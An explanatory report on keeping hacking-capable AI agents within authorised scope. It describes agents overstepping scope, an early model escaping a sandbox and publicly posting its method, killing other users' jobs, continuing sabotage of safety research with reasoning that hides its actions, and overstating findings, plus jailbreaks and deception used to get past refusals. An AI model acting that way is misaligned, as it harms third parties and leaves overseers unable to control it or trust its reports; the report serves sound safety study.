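# Can AI systems with hacking skill be kept from destructive actions?

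## What it means to constrain an AI system that can attack computers

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a command line or a web browser, that acts over many steps with little or no human input. By 2026 the best agents could find weaknesses in computer systems, break in and move on to other machines, working for many hours without help. Security professionals want that skill for penetration testing, in which a hired tester attacks a system, with the owner's permission, to find weak points before a criminal does. The same skill also allows destructive actions, which damage, delete, take over or expose systems or data without the owner's permission.

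Companies and governments therefore constrain these agents, and they need to know which constraints they can rely on. This became pressing in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI, a government body that tests advanced models) each disclosed that agents under test had taken unrequested actions on real systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recounts these disclosures.

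### Staying within permission

Suppose a company tells an agent to test its web server, and the agent finds a backup server on the same network. The backup server may belong to the company, or to a hosting firm that keeps other customers' data on it. Nothing on the machine shows who owns it, and using it would be the quickest way to finish the job.

Scope is the set of systems and actions that a task permits. An AI system is practically aligned if, in actual use, it stays within what people have authorised it to do, whatever its inner values. Here the scope covers only the web server, so a practically aligned agent leaves the backup server alone and reports it, or stops to ask. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its public account of how its models should behave, similarly says that an agent that cannot finish within its scope should tell the user and seek approval, even where stepping outside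 seems to be in the user's interest. OpenAI also prohibits hacking unless the instructions explicitly authorise it. Real scopes can be just as plain. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) gave agents a list of address ranges at a university and told them not to access or test any address outside it.

Having good values is different from being practically aligned. Suppose the agent notices that the backup server holds medical records and is open to anyone. If it cares about the patients, it might break in to close the hole. Despite its kind motive, it would have entered a machine without permission and might have broken something it did not understand. Under OpenAI's rules, which cover even this case, the company's models should never act directly to benefit humanity unless someone explicitly instructs them to. An agent that cares about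 nobody still counts as practically aligned as long as it keeps to the web server.

An agent's values are hard to inspect, but anyone with a full record of its actions can check whether it entered the backup server. Good values are still worth wanting as well, because no written scope covers every situation, and an agent that cares about strangers will probably handle the uncovered ones more carefully than one that does not.

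Containment, such as a firewall in front of the backup server, prevents an attack but doesn't show what the agent would do without it. AISI's *Incident Report* concludes that containment should work even if the model chooses to test its limits. Anthropic, in its assessment of its own incidents, says the model should behave properly when the other layers of protection fail. Penetration testing needs both containment and good behavior, because an agent has to reach live systems to do the work. *ScopeJudge* (2026) points out that those systems belong to clients, that often nobody can reproduce them, and that a single out-of-bounds action harms a third party.

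*ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents keep to a scope when keeping to it means failing. In each of its 30 security tasks, an agent can reach the goal only by doing something the scope forbids. In one, an agent with an ordinary helpdesk account has to find out whether the account can read a restricted ticket. It can, but only if the agent first reassigns the ticket to itself, which the instructions rule out. Eight models solved between 12.2% and 81.1% of the tasks when no scope was stated, and stayed within scope in 34.4% to 86.7% of runs when one was. Differences in skill did not match differences in restraint. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 10 percentage points above Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 35.6 points above it on keeping to scope. Agents would probably violate scope less often in ordinary work, since every task here forced a choice between failing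 and overstepping.

Having a person work with the agent does not remove the problem. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 40 participants eight hours each on identical networks with the same written scope. Of the 20 who could use an AI agent, 15 tested something out of scope at least once, compared with 2 of the 20 who could not. The assisted group also reported more valid weaknesses, 15.3 per person against 5.6. But everyone in that group used the same model, which Yu and colleagues chose partly because it seldom interrupted security work on safety grounds. Other models might lead to less out-of-scope testing.

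### The owner's permission

Anthropic, in a description of its filters, says that all security capabilities are dual use. The owner's permission separates a penetration test from a crime. In its explanatory report on the Convention on Cybercrime, the Council of Europe holds that unauthorised intrusion should in principle be illegal in itself, but exempts access that the owner has authorised, for instance to test the system. Under section 17 of Britain's *Computer Misuse Act 1990*, a person's access is unauthorised if they are not entitled to control access and lack consent from someone who is. The company in the example can therefore consent to an attack on its own web server but not on the hosting firm's machine, although the agent's commands could be identical in both cases.

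Often the model cannot check whether an attack is authorized. A user who writes "this is my server" may be honest, lying or mistaken, and the model can't tell which from the words alone. Documents do not settle the question, since a person who would lie about owning a server could also forge a letter. The model may be able to reach a machine without anyone having agreed to an attack on it. A human tester in doubt can phone the client, but the model can only ask whoever is giving it instructions, and that person may be lying.

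### Misuse and unsanctioned action

Misuse is harm that a user intends and gets the model to help with. For example, a thief might claim to own a company's web server and send an agent to steal from it. An unsanctioned action is one that the model takes beyond its task's permitted limits, without anyone asking for it. This would happen if the company itself sent the agent, and the agent broke into the hosting firm's backup server along the way. OpenAI's *Model Spec* similarly lists harmful instructions and misaligned goals as separate risks.

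Misuse and unsanctioned actions need different defences because the user is an adversary in the first case and an ally in the second. A user who intends misuse also writes the agent's instructions, so a carefully worded scope is useless, because a thief can include the victim's server in it. Requiring the user's approval doesn't help either, because the thief will give it. When the agent takes unsanctioned actions, the user's original request is innocent, so even a model very well trained to refuse criminals has no reason to refuse it. Checking the user's identity only confirms that an honest person sent the agent.

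Criminal law has the same imbalance. Under sections 1 and 3 of the *Computer Misuse Act 1990*, a person commits an offence only if they know that the access or the act is unauthorised. The maximum sentence is two years for unauthorised access and ten for impairing a computer. Those penalties may deter a thief, but a company whose agent accessed the backup server without the company's knowledge may have committed neither offence, even though the hosting firm has lost its data.

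### The constraints in use

A refusal is a model's trained decision not to carry out a request. It needs no controls outside the model, but it depends on how the model interprets the request, and models vary widely in how often they refuse. The trade publication TechInformed reported on a test of hacking tasks in which six of eight leading models almost never refused.

A cyber classifier is a separate program that reads a model's inputs and outputs and blocks prohibited hacking work. Anthropic uses classifiers on its Opus and Sonnet models to block work that is almost always malicious, such as writing ransomware, and risky work that defenders also do, such as exploiting vulnerabilities.

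Access limits determine who may use a model and with how many restrictions. Under verified access, a developer gives vetted security professionals a model with fewer restrictions. Applicants to Anthropic's scheme supply proof of identity, a description of their work and a statement of their security controls. These limits do not apply to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run outside the developer's control.

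A permission check is a test that an agent's proposed action must pass before it runs. A fixed rule, a person, or another model can apply the test. In the example, a check that compares each target with the list of permitted addresses would stop the agent at the backup server if the list is correct.

A sandbox is an isolated computing environment meant to keep an agent away from outside systems. Anthropic now asks external testers to run hacking evaluations in a sandbox with no internet access by default, and to verify its configuration before each evaluation.

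A live monitor watches an agent as it works and can block an action or end the task. An offline monitor reviews the records afterwards, which is too late to block an action, but it can uncover damage and help people prevent a repeat.

Several of these measures were developed to address misuse. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a survey from August 2026, covers five practices: filtering the training data, further training after that, monitoring, access control and evaluations before release. It leaves out sandboxes and action-by-action permission checks, which is reasonable for a survey of misuse, but a developer could follow all five practices and still have nothing to stop an agent that oversteps its permissions from reaching the backup server.

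### Why testers switch some of them off

A capability test is meant to find out what a model could do for a determined attacker. If a classifier blocks the attack halfway, the result measures the classifier rather than the model's ability. AISI has therefore tested models with the developers' classifiers disabled. It has also given agents open internet access, since a capable human attacker would have it. A test that underrated the model could lead a developer to release it with too little protection.

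Hacking evaluations run very capable models with unusually few safeguards, on tasks that reward them for getting round obstacles. Anthropic observes that these evaluations favour persistence and creativity in probing the surroundings, and that testers run them many thousands of times. With refusals weakened and classifiers off, safety depends on the sandbox, any monitoring and the model's own judgement. Anthropic has conceded that in its evaluations it relied largely on one layer, the configuration of the environment.

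### What "reliable" requires

The number of runs matters because small failure rates add up. If a constraint fails with probability p on each try, and the tries are independent, it survives n tries with probability (1−p)^n. The chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1−p)^n.

A constraint that fails on average once in 1,000 tries has a 9.5% chance of failing at least once over 100 tries and a 63% chance over 1,000. Over 10,000 tries, a failure is all but certain. To keep the risk across 1,000 tries down to 1%, the constraint would have to fail no more than about once in 100,000 tries.

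Hostile users make many of those tries. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), sophisticated attackers could get past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. If the attempts were independent, each would succeed roughly 7% of the time, so a safeguard that stops 93 attempts in 100 would still fail about half the time against someone who tries ten times. Real attempts are not independent, because an attacker learns from each failure. Failures by agents that overstep their limits are not independent either, because one wrong setting can expose every run of a test at once. Those failures come in clusters, so a long clean record under correct settings is weak evidence of what will happen under a wrong one.

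The usual approach is defence in depth, which means using several protections so that one can fail without disaster. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) argues for it on the grounds that no single safety technique is reliable enough alone. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that if layers fail independently, their miss rates multiply. Three layers that each miss 10% of attacks would then together miss 0.1% (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1).

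Three layers that each miss 10% of cases together miss only 0.1% if they fail independently. Suppose instead that a single cause defeats all three in 1% of cases, and that in the rest each still misses 10% independently. The combined miss rate is then 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001, or about 1.1%, which is eleven times higher. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), on protection systems at the Large Hadron Collider, makes the general point that even a small common cause can dominate the failure rate of the whole system. It suggests building layers that differ in kind, for example in what they measure, the technology they use and where they get their power.

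Safety layers built from AI models are unlikely to fail independently. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment in which programs written by different models failed the same tests far more often than they would have by chance. A majority vote among five improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if the failures had been independent. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) describes similar overlap among stacked defences against hostile prompts. A bad argument that persuaded an agent may also persuade a monitor that reads the agent's reasoning. Anthropic found that this happened when it ran one of its offline monitors on a past incident.

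Multiplying miss rates therefore overstates how much protection a set of constraints gives. It is safer to check whether each constraint holds against a hostile user, against a model that oversteps on an honest user's job, and after a mistake in the set-up. A sound firewall in front of the backup server stops an overstepping agent whatever its reasoning, but a single wrong setting can disable it. An instruction to leave the backup server alone still applies if the firewall fails, but it restrains only an agent that obeys it, and a thief would never write it.

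## The 2025 espionage campaign and how refusals fare against hostile users

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how hackers used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, against roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A handful of the attacks succeeded. Anthropic has high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said China does not support hacking, according to *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks*.

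The hackers chose the targets and built a program that assigned tasks to many copies of Claude and tracked the results. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. It surveyed networks, looked for weaknesses, wrote attack code, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by its value to a spy. At the peak it made thousands of requests, often several per second.

The attackers stepped in at perhaps four to six points in each campaign. They approved the move from surveying a network to attacking it, the use of stolen credentials to get further into it, and the final choice of data to take. In one typical sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings before approving the attack. Because the attackers gave these approvals, the reviews did not protect anyone.

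Claude also often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, reporting credentials that did not work or presenting public information as a discovery. The hackers therefore had to check every result, which Anthropic considers a remaining obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. But nobody designed this obstacle as a safeguard, and it will presumably shrink as models become more accurate.

Anthropic's detection systems flagged the activity in mid-September 2025 because it was so persistent. Over the next ten days the company mapped the operation, banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. By then some of the intrusions had succeeded, and Anthropic found signs that the group had given other teams lasting access to the breached networks. Banning the accounts cut the group off from Claude but could not remove intruders from those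 networks.

### Doubts about the account

Many security researchers were unconvinced. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the traces that let other organisations look for the same intruder, and that existing defences already detect the techniques it described. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the case but said outsiders still could not tell which tasks AI had sped up or how often humans had to intervene. CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* reported both criticisms and a reply from Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team. Klein said the company had shared indicators privately with partners, and that humans had built the framework, which was the hardest part. In his view, the work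 would otherwise have taken a team of about ten people, but it still needed a human operator.

According to The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused Anthropic of using dubious studies to get open models regulated out of existence. Meta publishes open-weight models, so it also had a stake in that argument. In TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*, Dan Tentler, the founder of a security firm, doubted Anthropic's central claim, refusing to believe that attackers could get models to do things that nobody else could.

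Klein's reply concedes a lot. The 80 to 90% figure measures effort rather than difficulty, and it doesn't show how much the hackers could have done with ordinary automated tools. Outsiders cannot check the figure without Anthropic's logs. Tentler's objection has held up less well, because investigators have since recovered other attackers' logs and found that models complied with the attackers' requests.

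### Why the refusals failed

Anthropic trains Claude extensively to avoid harmful behaviour, so the hackers deceived it into taking part. They lied about who they were, and Claude had no way to check. Their framework also hid the overall purpose from Claude, so each request looked like routine technical work.

This kind of deception is easy in security work because an honest tester and a thief make many of the same requests. Better training may help a model notice an implausible story or a suspicious pattern, but the model still cannot tell from its training whether a plausible story is true.

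Refusals work better when a request reveals its purpose. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) describes an attacker who copied Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, onto someone else's server. The server's owner found the files and passed them to researchers at OALABS, who analysed more than 1,000 sessions. The attacker gave vague instructions and left most of the technical work to Claude. Across those sessions, Claude blocked requests on policy grounds nine times and Codex once.

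Most of the blocks came when the attacker asked how to make money from stolen data, which an authorised tester would have no reason to do. He had already stolen the data by then. He got round most of the blocks, although the logs contain no evidence that he made any money. The researchers opposed broader refusals because they thought these would hurt defenders more than attackers.

Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* draws on a larger collection of logs that attackers left behind. Most attackers persuaded models to comply without sophisticated methods, and this was true across models and platforms. In one case, a model repeatedly objected to working on a tool for flooding websites with traffic, but it had already built the basic version.

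Neither set of logs shows how often refusals fail. Investigators find logs from careless attackers, and they have more reason to study an attacker who broke into 14 companies than one who gave up after a refusal. The logs do show that ordinary criminals with little skill can get past refusals in real attacks.

### Misuse disclosed in 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic concludes that the way of working it documented in the espionage campaign had spread to every class of attacker it investigated.

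One was a Russian-speaking espionage operation with more than 20 targets, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Its AI agents checked whether security products had detected the group's malware and rebuilt it when they had. A new detection normally slows an attacker down, and Anthropic warns that this kind of automation could shift the burden back to the defenders. The group also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government body in North Africa.

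Criminals made similar use of Claude. Anthropic banned several suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment not to leak it. One affiliate broke into a software provider and used that access to steal data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. In a separate operation, a Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates targeted about fifty organisations and continuously searched for unknown software flaws. One of the group's automated workflows found more than a dozen possible flaws in a month.

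One French-speaking activist targeted 42 organisations, including European political parties, media outlets and think tanks, and broke into at least 14. He combined stolen records into a site where anyone could search by name for people linked to a political movement. For a month he ran the campaign entirely on stolen API keys, the codes that let a program use a model and charge the use to an account. The activity appeared under the names of the keys' owners, so a developer that knows who its customers are can still be wrong about who is using the model.

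Humans still chose the targets and reviewed the results in these cases. Anthropic notes that some of the most serious break-ins came from operations in which a person directed every step, so an attack can do great damage without being highly autonomous. All the hacking cases involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious hacking with Claude Fable or Claude Mythos, its most capable models, and says Mythos has safeguards that greatly reduce its usefulness for harmful hacking. These findings are encouraging, but they cover only the misuse Anthropic detected.

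Outside investigators found more attacks that used AI models. iTnews' *Attacker embeds Claude Code in mass credential harvesting op* describes a password-stealing operation that compromised more than 900 organisations with help from Claude Code. A security startup told The Information that a group called CyberCartel used models from Anthropic, SpaceX and the Chinese lab Moonshot AI against more than 400 financial targets in Latin America (*Hackers Used Claude and Grok to Fully Automate Attacks on Banks*). An attacker who uses models from several companies can continue when one model refuses or one company closes an account.

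The tally *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) lists 177 reported cases of attackers using AI in 2026, up to 17 November. In 79 of them, AI carried out part of the attack itself. The figures for 2025 were 80 and 13. Some of the increase may come from closer attention, since the tally counts published reports rather than attacks. Anthropic reports that between March 2025 and March 2026 it banned 832 accounts for breaking its rules on hacking.

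### Recent tests of refusals

Unlike case reports, tests can measure how often a model refuses. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) reports a September test by Scale, a company that sells such testing to AI developers. People wrote 1,849 prompts covering eight kinds of attacker capability and 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate. Scale gave the prompts to six models, and another language model judged the answers. An answer counted as a violation if it was offensive in purpose and specific enough to act on.

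The worst performer, an open-weight model, gave violating answers to 44% of the prompts (about 814). Every closed frontier model stayed under 16%, and the best two each stayed under 1% (at most 18 prompts).

These figures look far better than those in the test that TechInformed reported, where refusals were rare. Differences between the tasks probably explain much of the gap. A model can refuse a request that looks malicious and still do the same work when the request looks like part of a legitimate test.

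Scale's test also missed the main weakness that the espionage campaign exposed, because each prompt stood alone, with no follow-up. Oathout and colleagues themselves advise testers to judge a conversation as a whole, since attackers split a job into harmless-looking pieces. They also advise testing models as agents that write and run code. A violation rate under 1% on single prompts does not show how the same model would behave over several days of requests from a patient attacker.

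Attacks can succeed far more often over a longer conversation than in a single message. *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (2025) tested open-weight models with both kinds of attack. The longer ones succeeded between 26% and 93% of the time, depending on the model, which was two to ten times the rate for single messages. Closed models may resist longer attacks better, but testing them with single messages would not show whether they do.

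The Artificial Analysis Safety Index, launched on 1 December 2026, combines five evaluations, including one on hacking called CyberSecEval-AA. According to Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), a model earns a higher score by refusing harmful requests and by answering harmless ones of the same type, with more weight on the refusals. If only refusals counted, a model that refused everything would rank first.

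The index's design limits what it can show about hacking in two ways. It covers only harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use, whereas the espionage campaign relied on requests that security professionals also make. Artificial Analysis also tests closed models through their developers' own services but runs open-weight models without safety classifiers. This fairly reflects what an attacker would face, but a closed model's better score may come partly from a filter around the model rather than from its trained refusals.

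The US Government Accountability Office's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026), which covered physical attacks rather than hacking, found that the agency's testers triggered the safeguards of Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini but got past them every time.

### What a low violation rate means when an attacker can retry

A low violation rate shows that a model will turn away most people who openly ask for help with an attack and give up after a refusal. It also means a persistent attacker will probably need many attempts, which gives the developer more chances to notice. But an attacker needs only one useful answer. If each try independently had a 16% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in four tries would be slightly better than even. At 1%, it would take 69 tries to reach about the same odds.

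If attempts are not independent, the odds can shift towards either the attacker or the defender. A model may refuse a particular request however often someone repeats it. But one tactic may also work much better than the average. Suppose a model gave 18 violating answers in Scale's test, all from one of the 20 tactics. If Scale used the tactics equally often, that tactic covered about 92 prompts and worked about one time in five. An attacker who discovered this would use only that tactic.

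FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) measures this danger more directly. The research nonprofit looked for universal jailbreaks, which it defines as reusable methods that succeed on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a given field. It ran several hundred thousand automated prompts against four models and estimated how much an attacker with the same tools would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak.

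Finding a jailbreak for Grok 4.5 cost $24 for hacking alone and $58 for a method that worked in every field tested. Jailbreaking Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one in this way would probably cost more than $14,000. Even $14,000 would be a small sum for a state or a successful extortion gang. These costs assume an attacker who makes little effort, and FAR.AI expects that an expert could find many more jailbreaks.

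FAR.AI tested each developer's safeguards together, including filters and monitors, so the strong results do not establish how well refusals would work alone. The other layers matter most when an attacker keeps trying. Each failed attempt on a closed model leaves a record that the developer can use to ban the account or fix the weakness. FAR.AI describes a race between an attacker who may find a vulnerable model and security staff who may notice the attempts first. In the espionage campaign, staff noticed only after the first break-ins.

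### What open-weight models do to the value of refusals

An attacker who downloads a model can retry without anyone watching. AISI explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that developers cannot reliably monitor, filter or ban users once a model's weights are public. Users can often train away the model's refusals with little difficulty, and the developer cannot recall the copies. AISI encountered few refusals when it tested recent open-weight models. DeepSeek V4-Pro declined a few hacking tasks, and AISI got past this with a few retries.

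A closed model's refusal protects potential victims mainly when no freely available model can do the job as well. If an open-weight model could do the same job, the refusal only delays the attacker until they switch. After a model refused one attacker's request, Cisco Talos watched the attacker switch to an uncensored version, which completed the task.

AISI estimates that the best open-weight models trail the closed frontier by four to seven months in hacking skill, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The open-weight model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) on short tasks. In simulated attacks on whole networks, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025). The espionage group was using Claude in September 2025, before either Claude model came out. Anyone could therefore probably download a model with comparable skill about nine months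 after Anthropic detected the campaign, although AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders.

Price does not hold attackers back either. A long run on one of AISI's simulated networks cost about $85 with either of those Claude models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the less capable DeepSeek V4-Pro.

Yet attackers have kept using closed models. Tiffany Saade, a researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that she found it odd for a Chinese state group to choose Claude, since the group had private models available and Anthropic was likely to detect it. She suggested that the group may have wanted the attention. A simpler explanation is that Claude was better at the work or easier to use, and its refusals were too weak to cancel that advantage. If so, stronger refusals would deprive attackers of that advantage, even if they all switched to open-weight models.

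How much attackers would lose by switching to open-weight models depends on how far those models trail the leading closed ones. In April 2026, two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking skill that AISI has seen, and AISI does not claim to know whether open-weight models will match them as quickly. Until they do, strong safeguards on the leading closed models give defenders time to find and fix weaknesses. That time depends on every frontier developer having such safeguards, because an attacker whom Claude Fable 5 refuses can try Grok 4.5 before settling for an older model.

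## Claude Mythos Preview and the limiting of access

A developer can avoid relying on refusals by keeping a model away from the public. Strangers then have no chance to get the model's help by lying. Anthropic did this on 7 April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time. It gave the model only to selected organisations, under terms that restricted them to security work.

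### Why Anthropic withheld the model

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its report on Claude Mythos Preview's abilities and safety tests, gives the model's hacking skill as the main reason for limiting access. With little human guidance, Mythos Preview found flaws that the software's developers did not know about, and it often turned them into working attacks. Anthropic decided to let defenders use this skill before attackers could.

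Anthropic states that its decision to restrict access to Claude Mythos Preview did not stem from its Responsible Scaling Policy, the framework it uses to manage catastrophic risks. The company could have released the model and still complied with the policy, so the restriction depended on the judgement of the people in charge.

Anthropic gave defenders access to the model through a programme called Project Glasswing. *Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) names eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also extended access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The participants were to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems and in open-source software before attackers had similar tools, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits for the work. The model had already found thousands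 of serious flaws, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

### How large the jump was

Mythos Preview scored 83% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws in real software from a short description. Claude Opus 4.6, the previous best Claude model, scored 67%. Mythos Preview also solved every Cybench challenge that Anthropic ran. Cybench is a set of capture-the-flag exercises, where a model must retrieve a hidden piece of data from a target machine. A test that a model passes every time cannot measure how much further its skill goes, so longer and more realistic tests are more informative.

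AISI tested whether Claude Mythos Preview could carry out an attack on a simulated company network. The attack takes 32 steps, from first surveying the network to taking all of it over, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed the attack in three of ten attempts, and that no model had completed it before. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

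The network was an easy target in some ways, because AISI gave the model initial access, nobody was defending the network, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself, but would not say whether it could attack well-defended ones.

Some security specialists suspected that Mythos Preview's hacking abilities had been exaggerated. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, examined the public evidence and distinguished finding flaws from exploiting them. It combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks, most of which measure exploitation, and found Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Part of the public disagreement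 arose because some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5, while Glasswing partners received a stronger one.

The evidence on finding flaws was weaker. Across 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws on public record was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing also paid for a lot of searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw in curl, a heavily checked open-source project, and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools.

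Epoch AI's finding is stronger support for restricting access than for the publicity about the model. Intruders need a working attack, while defenders can repair a flaw without one, although having one helps to prove that the flaw is real. If the clearest advance was in exploitation, Anthropic was withholding the part of hacking skill that matters most to criminals.

Mythos Preview is no longer the most capable model. In June, its successor, Mythos 5, completed 36.7% of runs on a benchmark of whole attacks, compared with 29.2% for Mythos Preview. By October, Anthropic was offering vetted security teams Claude Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1.

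### Why a better-aligned model might be riskier

Anthropic called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model by a significant margin, but also said that it probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any model it had released. Alignment here covers the model's honesty and goals as well as whether it follows its instructions. The company compares the model to a careful, experienced mountain guide, who may put clients in more danger than a careless novice because people hire experienced guides for harder climbs and follow them to more dangerous places.

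A more skilled model can do more damage when something goes wrong. During internal use, a researcher asked an early version of Mythos Preview to end one evaluation job, and it shut down every user's similar jobs despite warnings to be careful. In another case, a tester told an early version to try to escape a sandbox and send a message to the researcher. It did both, then posted details of its method on several public websites without being asked or authorized to. A less capable model would not have escaped, so it would have had no method to post.

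A more capable model also tends to solve problems in ways an ordinary user would not think of, so a user who skims its work is less likely to notice a dangerous step. Because the model usually succeeds, people give it more freedom and check it less. Anthropic itself used Mythos Preview widely, often with more permissions and less human involvement than it had allowed earlier models.

Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents during internal use of the model. Nearly all of them, including all the most severe, involved early versions, and Anthropic changed the training in response. It believes the model was trying to finish the user's task by unacceptable means rather than pursuing a hidden goal, though the incidents would still be failures of practical alignment.

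### The destructive-action tests

To test for destructive actions, Anthropic has the model take over a half-finished job on a live system, which another model simulates so that nothing real can break. The job is hard to finish without side effects, time is short, and no one is available to give guidance. The model should investigate, try safe options, and stop if none works.

A model can fail the evaluation in two ways. A destructive failure means taking harmful or very risky steps that nobody authorised, such as disrupting other users. An ineffective failure means giving up before looking properly for a safe solution. Counting both prevents a model from getting a perfect score by refusing to do anything.

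Mythos Preview acted destructively in 0.3% of cases and was ineffective through excessive caution in another 0.5%. Summaries of the test often give only the combined figure of 0.8%. Anthropic shows the older models' results only as bars in a chart. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, an unofficial set of notes on the system card, reads the totals from the chart as 25.0% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.2% for Opus 4.6. These totals also combine both kinds of failure, so 25.0% is not the rate at which Opus 4.5 acted destructively.

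For a more realistic comparison, Anthropic selected sessions from its staff's work with Claude Code in which a model had done something destructive without explicit permission, such as deleting files or stopping jobs. It cut off each session's record just before the destructive step, had Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 each choose the next action, and used another language model to judge whether each choice was destructive.

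According to the same unofficial notes, the rates were far higher, with Mythos Preview choosing a destructive action in 18% to 25% of cases and Opus 4.6 in 40% to 48%, depending on the set of records. Anthropic confirms that all the rates were below 50% and that Mythos Preview chose destructive actions less often than Opus 4.6 on both sets.

The results differ mainly because Anthropic chose different starting points. In the simulated test, the model began with a tempting job and could still handle it well. In the replayed sessions, it began one step before a point where some model had gone wrong, which excluded all the sessions that went smoothly. A rate of 18% to 25% under those conditions is compatible with a very low rate in everyday work.

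Neither test measures how often destructive actions happen in everyday use. The simulated jobs are more tempting than most real ones, which would raise the measured rate, but a model may also behave better when it can tell that a system is fake. Even a rate of 0.3% would be too high for an agent with free access to important systems. If the failures were independent, the chance of at least one destructive action would be 26% over 100 such jobs and 95% over 1,000.

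Each replayed session was also chosen because the model that produced it had failed, which biases the comparison against that model. Anthropic dealt with this by using sessions from both Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview did better on both sets, but the size of its lead varied a lot between them, so it would be unwise to rely on any exact ratio.

### Whether the argument holds

One way to check Anthropic's argument is to treat risk as the number of chances to do harm, times the probability of failing at each, times the damage per failure. Better alignment lowers the probability of failure. On the simulated test, total failures fell about tenfold between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. If people gave the new model four times as many risky jobs, and each failure did three times the damage, the total risk would still rise by about 17%. On the replayed sessions, the failure rate fell by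 only about half, so doubling the number of risky jobs would be enough to cancel the improvement.

The argument is therefore valid, but whether the risk rose depends on how often the model fails, how much more freedom users allow it, and how much worse its failures are. Anthropic has measured failure rates in tests but has given no comparable figures for the other two. It rates the overall risk as "very low, but higher than for previous models", which is milder than the mountain guide comparison suggests.

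Users control part of that risk. If a company gives Mythos Preview the same jobs, permissions and supervision as Opus 4.6, the model has no more chances to do harm than before. A more skilled model can do more with the same permissions, but containment can limit this too. Outside testers found that an early version could escape sandboxes that had known weaknesses or were misconfigured, but it found no new way out of one that was properly configured and up to date.

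Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026), in *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, reject the comparison with a mountain guide because climbers choose to climb, whereas most people affected by AI are more like passengers on a plane with AI as its engine. This is a fair objection about who bears the risk, and it applies to a hosting firm whose server an agent enters while working for someone else. But it does not change the arithmetic, because a third party's losses belong in the damage term whether or not that party chose to take part.

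A more serious doubt is whether Mythos Preview was the best-aligned model at all. Outside testers gave it tasks in which earlier steps had already begun to sabotage AI safety research, to see whether it would continue. An early version did so in 12% of cases and a later one in 7%, compared with 3% for Opus 4.6. When Mythos Preview did continue, its written reasoning did not match its actions 65% of the time, compared with 5% for Opus 4.6. Real users may seldom put a model in that position, and the testers saw no sabotage in tasks that did not begin with it. Still, a monitor that relies on written reasoning would have had more trouble with Mythos Preview than with Opus 4.6.

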